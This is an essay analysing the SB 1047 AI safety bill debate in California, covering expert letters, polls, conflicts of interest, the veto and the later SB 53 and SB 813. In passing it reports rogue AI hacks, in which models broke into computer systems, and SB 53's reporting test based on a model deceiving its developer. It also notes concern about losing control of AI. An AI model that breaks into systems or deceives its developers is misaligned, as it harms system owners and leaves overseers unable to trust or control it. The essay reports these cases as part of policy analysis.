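As forecast, more capable models appeared within the year, including Grok-3. Developers also became more worried about misuse. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. NetChoice and its allies had called such harms "entirely theoretical" a year earlier. In July 2025, OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent.

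It is less clear that these events made the veto look like a mistake. No AI model had caused a critical harm by August 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI had added their safeguards without SB 1047. Supporters of the bill could answer that the next company might be less careful, while opponents could say that voluntary precautions had worked. The facts fit both views because the two sides disagree about how much to rely on companies' good behaviour.

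California's politicians moved partway towards the professors' position. After the veto, Newsom appointed Li and others to advise on AI policy. In September 2025, the legislature cited the resulting report in SB 53, along with testimony, as reflecting advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks. Newsom signed that bill less than 14 months after the professors' letter, but the legislature had left out several measures the professors had called basic.

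Stronger evidence came in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the Trump administration, which had opposed state regulation of AI, then briefly considered requiring a government review of the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary. NetChoice's letter had cited research claiming that language models could not acquire new skills and so posed no existential threat, an argument that looks much weaker after Mythos. These events fell outside the professors' one-year limit, but they support the broader warning that serious risks could emerge within years rather than decades.

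Later in 2026, Pho reported that SB 53 did not cover the first rogue AI hacks. The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains how that could happen. If a model breaks into a computer system without causing death, injury or catastrophic damage, its developer generally has to report the incident only if the model also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 1047's broader definition required only a demonstrable increase in the risk of a critical harm, without deception or actual harm. Whether a particular hack met that test would have been debatable, but the state would have been more likely to hear about it under SB 1047.

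## Expert opinion as evidence

Few of the predictions about SB 1047 came with data, so politicians relied heavily on who was making them. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed the bill and said people viewed Li as "California's top AI academic and researcher". Senator Scott Wiener's office said the two most cited AI researchers of all time, Hinton and Bengio, supported the bill.

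Hinton and Bengio know a great deal about neural networks, Lessig about law, and Li about academic research, but none of them pointed to a record of forecasting how companies such as Meta respond to regulation. A high citation count shows that other researchers have found someone's papers useful, but it isn't evidence of skill at such forecasts. Nor is a Turing Award enough to settle the question, because Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and LeCun, who shared the award with them, asked for a veto.

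### Counting the signatures

| List | People at universities | Other signers |
|---|---|---|
| University of California statement, by Context Fund's count | 64, of whom 43 were in California | 6 from industry |
| Veto letter of September 2024 | 21 (10 faculty, 8 students, 3 others) | About 200, including roughly 100 founders and executives and 20 investors |
| Supporters, by the sponsors' count | "Over 70" researchers | Counted separately |

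The first three names on the *Open Letter* urging a veto are Berkeley professors, but fewer than one in ten of its 224 signatories gave a university as their affiliation. The letter has 228 entries because four people appear twice. Some academic opponents of the bill, such as Ben Recht, are not on the list.

By these counts, the academics were almost evenly divided. The University of California statement against the bill had 64 signers, and adding the veto letter brings the opponents to at most 85, since some people may have signed both. CalChamber listed the campuses and ranks of the University of California signers without giving a total. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action claimed over 70 academic supporters for the bill, but their press release names only a few, so readers can't check who counted as a researcher.

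Even perfect lists of signatories would not measure how many researchers supported the bill, because people chose whether to sign. Suppose that 10,000 academics worked on AI and 7,000 of them supported the bill. If 1 percent of the supporters and 2.3 percent of the opponents signed a letter or op-ed, the lists would have 70 supporters and 69 opponents. A field with 7,000 opponents and 3,000 supporters could produce the same totals. The totals depend on who heard about a letter, who felt strongly and how hard the organizers worked.

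The signatures were not independent either. Seven signers of the veto letter worked for the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, six for the software company Kindo, and five for the policy group Abundance Institute. Colleagues share an employer and have probably discussed the letter, so their signatures are weaker evidence than the same number from strangers.

A few comments on the letter are more useful than the signatures because they describe what the writers were doing. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote that his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of SB 1047. His comment is evidence that the bill worried at least one AI company, although moving would not have exempted the company while it still did business in the state. Cole Roberts, who runs a healthcare startup, wrote that it could not do its work without open-source AI.

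Measuring what researchers thought would have required a survey that gave a random sample of them a neutral description of the bill and reported the response rate. Neither Li nor the four professors cited such a survey. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, wrote that the field "lacks consensus" on the evidence needed for policy, and gave the debate over SB 1047 as an example. They cited no survey either, but their 17 authors included Li and Ion Stoica, who opposed the bill. Opponents had no obvious reason to understate how many researchers agreed with them, so this is some evidence that the field was divided.

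Experts' statements about AI risk are poor evidence of their positions on SB 1047. In 2023, 350 researchers, executives and engineers signed a warning organized by the Center for AI Safety, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it, but OpenAI later opposed SB 1047.

### Polls of Californians

The sponsors also claimed the support of 77 percent of California voters. Their press release doesn't give the question's wording, but the figure appears to come from a question about requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks, in a poll for the Center for AI Safety. Pollsters for the California Chamber of Commerce told people that the bill would create a state agency to decide how companies could develop models, and that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars. They found more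 opposition than support.

Most people had probably never heard of SB 1047, so they were reacting to the pollster's one- or two-sentence description of it. The first description left out the costs. The second was worse, because a startup that never trained or extensively fine-tuned a very expensive model had no obligations under the bill, and the August amendments removed the new agency.

TIME reported that polls suggested majority support for the bill, and an opinion piece in The Guardian described similar results among Republicans and Democrats. Most Californians probably wanted companies to test dangerous models. That is relevant to how much risk the public was willing to accept, but it isn't evidence of whether Meta would have stopped publishing weights.

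### Who had something to gain

When Li wrote her op-ed, she was also building World Labs, a company that develops AI models of three-dimensional spaces. Andreessen Horowitz and two other investors led its initial funding of $230 million, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. Andreessen Horowitz was one of the bill's most active opponents. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, called the firm's campaign a "winning crusade", and three people from the firm signed the veto letter.

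*Fortune* introduced Li to readers of the op-ed as a computer scientist. Lovely complained in *With Newsom’s veto, big tech beats democracy* that neither the magazine nor the members of Congress who cited her mentioned the startup or its investor. But Goldman (2024) had already reported the connection in *Fortune* three months earlier, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) mentioned the startup when it summarized her argument in September. *Fortune* should still have disclosed the connection to readers of the op-ed.

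SB 1047 would have covered World Labs only if the company spent more than 40 percent of its $230 million on computing for a single model, or did a very large fine-tune of someone else's covered model. Its direct stake in the bill was therefore fairly small. Andreessen Horowitz had a broader stake because it invested in many AI companies. The Guardian's opinion piece accused Li of parroting the firm's talking points, but people with similar worries often make similar arguments independently.

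Other academic opponents had business ties that their university titles did not show. LeCun signed as a professor at New York University while working as Meta's chief AI scientist. Stoica and Matei Zaharia, who signed as Berkeley professors, had co-founded Databricks, which published an open-weight model in 2024.

The supporters had interests too. A note under Bengio's op-ed praising the bill disclosed that the office of Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, had facilitated the article. Stuart Russell signed the August letter as director of a Berkeley centre for AI safety research, and a safety law might bring that field more money and attention. The bill's sponsors also had close ties to the field. One of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is the political arm of the organization behind the 2023 warning, which Hinton and Bengio had signed.

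The most specific accusation was that Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, had a financial interest in the bill because he owned shares in an AI company. One comment on the veto letter alleged that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill. Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of shares in response, according to *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a sympathetic account. He also advised Elon Musk's xAI. Musk supported the bill even though it would probably have regulated xAI.

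An expert's interest in the outcome is a reason to check their argument, and it matters most when the argument contains little that can be checked. Anyone can compare Li's account of the kill switch with the text of the bill, so her investors are irrelevant to whether it was accurate. They matter more for her prediction of a "death knell" for academic AI, because she offered little besides her own judgement to support it. The same is true of the four professors' assurance that catastrophic risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify precautions.

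It is also hard to know whether the interest or the opinion came first. Russell may have founded a safety centre because he was worried about AI, and Li's support for open research could easily predate her company.

### Members of Congress and the op-ed

Representative Zoe Lofgren's first letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, is dated August 7, the day after Li's op-ed. Lofgren makes a similar argument about the kill switch but doesn't mention Li, and three pages with footnotes probably took more than a day to prepare. Lofgren cites the federal report on open weights and a research paper on the effects of open models.

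Li's influence is much clearer in what followed. On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom for a veto, and Lovely reports that their letter cited the op-ed prominently. In her statement the next day, Pelosi wanted California to help "small entrepreneurs and academia", not big technology companies, dominate AI, which is close to Li's point about universities and "little tech". Pelosi may have had another motive, since Brice (2024) notes in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger would either save* that Wiener was interested in her House seat and might have run against her daughter.

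Pelosi's praise for Li added no new evidence about open models, because repeating an expert's prediction does not independently support it. The basis for the prediction had also become harder to trace, since readers of Pelosi's statement would learn that a leading expert opposed the bill but not that Li's op-ed cited no studies.

Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo gave a more independent basis for their views in an August 19 letter to Assembly speaker Robert Rivas. According to the House Science Committee Democrats, the two had consulted the committee's scientists, engineers and lawyers, and attached a staff memo on the latest amendments. The committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 with AI risks as a major focus.

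However, their evidence was uneven. To show that the science was unsettled, they cited a paper arguing that language models' apparently sudden new abilities can result from how researchers score the tests. This finding is a good reason to distrust reports of sudden jumps, but it doesn't show that models lack dangerous abilities. If abilities grow smoothly, tests may even give earlier warning of dangerous ones.

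Wiener also relied on experts when he answered Lofgren's first letter. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Esvelt's expertise is relevant to that prediction, but it is not evidence of whether Wiener's bill would have prevented an attack or how much it would have burdened researchers.

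### Newsom's veto message

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not adopt Li's argument about academic research. He did not mention open models or the kill switch, or say that the bill would harm universities. He gave research and education institutions part of the credit for California's lead in AI and promised to work with academia, among others, on what to do next. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation in a single clause, without evidence or explanation.

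Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 covered models based on their cost and size. He thought that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether people used a system for risky purposes, such as making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

Newsom's complaint that the bill covered only the most expensive models fits badly with Li's fear that it would eventually cover academic ones. A law based on his principle might apply to a university laboratory's $5 million biology model, which SB 1047 would not have covered.

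Newsom came closer to the academics on evidence. He wanted regulation to follow an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, a study of what they can do and how quickly that is changing. The University of California group had called AI risk forecasting unscientific. Five days before the veto, Bommasani and colleagues had written that there was "no solid evidence" behind the computing thresholds in Biden's executive order and the EU AI Act. They thought laws imposing major commitments should meet a high standard of evidence. Newsom may have read their paper, but he names no academic in his message.

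Governor Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. A later California State Assembly analysis described his concern as the "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers may act too late if they wait for proof of a danger, but may write the wrong rules if they act early.

In the sponsors' press release, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. This is partly true, but a law can be too strict with harmless uses of large models and still ignore dangerous small ones. Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, arguing that leading AI experts had helped write it. That argument relies on the experts' reputations and doesn't supply the evidence Newsom had asked for.

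A veto message gives only the reasons a governor is willing to publish. According to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), Meta, OpenAI and several wealthy investors, including Ron Conway, who had supported Newsom, also fought the bill. Academics may have had some influence in private. *A victory for innovation and open source*, an opponent's account, thanks Li and her Stanford institute for having "connected with politicians". Nobody outside the governor's office can say how much any of this affected the veto.

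Fortune (2024) reported on the day of the veto that Newsom had also proposed that a group of researchers led by Li develop guardrails for future legislation. He clearly trusted her, though he vetoed the bill mostly for reasons other than hers.

### What Li's working group concluded

Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. They published their final report on June 17, 2025. Senator Scott Wiener's office, which was promoting SB 53 at the time, summarized the report's approach as "trust, but verify" and acknowledged that the report endorsed no particular bill.

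The report's view of the evidence was closer to that of SB 1047's supporters. It found that evidence that AI models could help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had grown even since the group's draft in March, as had concern about losing control of AI. It based this partly on AI companies' own reports. Li's op-ed, ten months earlier, had not mentioned weapons. The report was a joint work, so it doesn't prove that she had changed her mind, but she put her name to an account that expressed much more concern about the risks.

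The group also wanted companies to disclose more about their safety practices. Its recommendations became the basis for much of SB 53. In September 2024, Li and her co-authors had already asked for more transparency about advanced models, including reports of stolen weights, and for a way to collect reports of harm after release.

Li had called the threshold in SB 1047 arbitrary. The report was less critical of thresholds, treating them as imperfect but necessary, and it advised lawmakers to plan for changing both the numbers and what they measure. The yearly reset in SB 1047 would have met only part of this advice, since it could change the number but not replace computing power with another measure, such as a model's number of users.

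### The supporters' letter for SB 813

All four professors who had backed SB 1047 signed another letter to California's lawmakers on April 17, 2025. The letter had 21 signers and supported SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom (2025), the nonprofit that published it, was also one of the bill's sponsors.

SB 813 proposed a very different system. The Attorney General would accredit independent organizations, made up of technical experts, industry leaders and people from civil society, to write safety standards and assess developers against them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would receive some legal protection under state law.

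In August 2024, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the public could not simply rely on companies' voluntary commitments. SB 813 was voluntary too, but it offered companies a reward for joining and let outsiders set the standards, so supporting both bills is consistent. The letter also says its signers might disagree about what other policies were needed. Still, SB 1047 relied on the threat of lawsuits to make developers careful, and SB 813 would have reduced that threat for developers that joined.

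The letter on SB 813 is no better supported than the earlier ones. It calls the bill "evidence-based" and says that similar models have worked for other new technologies, but doesn't name one or cite a study. Like the letter of August 2024, it relies mainly on its signers' authority.

Its list of signers is more interesting than its evidence. One signer, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, had called Newsom's decision "incredibly disappointing" in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (Aguirre, 2024). Another was Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists among the bill's opponents. The foundation had described some of the bill's measures as "ostensibly reasonable" but its enforcement as "chillingly vague". *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, a news item on Senator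 Jerry McNerney's website, likewise says that narrower proposals were winning over opponents of the wider bill.

### Where the two camps agreed

By September 2025, people on both sides of the SB 1047 debate supported making companies publish safety information and report serious incidents. Russell urged Newsom to sign SB 53, repeating his line about sandwich shops. Lofgren and Eshoo had already praised SB 1047's public reporting requirements. They had also praised its whistleblower protections, which the four professors had "strongly" endorsed. They liked the idea of CalCompute but wondered who would pay for it.

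These measures have little effect on the open models that academics use, because a company can publish a safety plan, report a theft and still release its weights. The agreement did not cover the parts of SB 1047 that had worried Li and the University of California group most, such as a developer's responsibility for modified copies and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Li's working group did not endorse a bill with those provisions, and Bengio had defended them as a democratic check on reckless companies.

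The two camps also disagreed about the burden of proof. Bommasani and colleagues wanted strong evidence of a risk before lawmakers imposed heavy obligations. The four professors accepted that the risks were uncertain but wanted precautions anyway. More research could narrow that disagreement by showing how dangerous the models are, but people would still differ over how much danger justifies a law.
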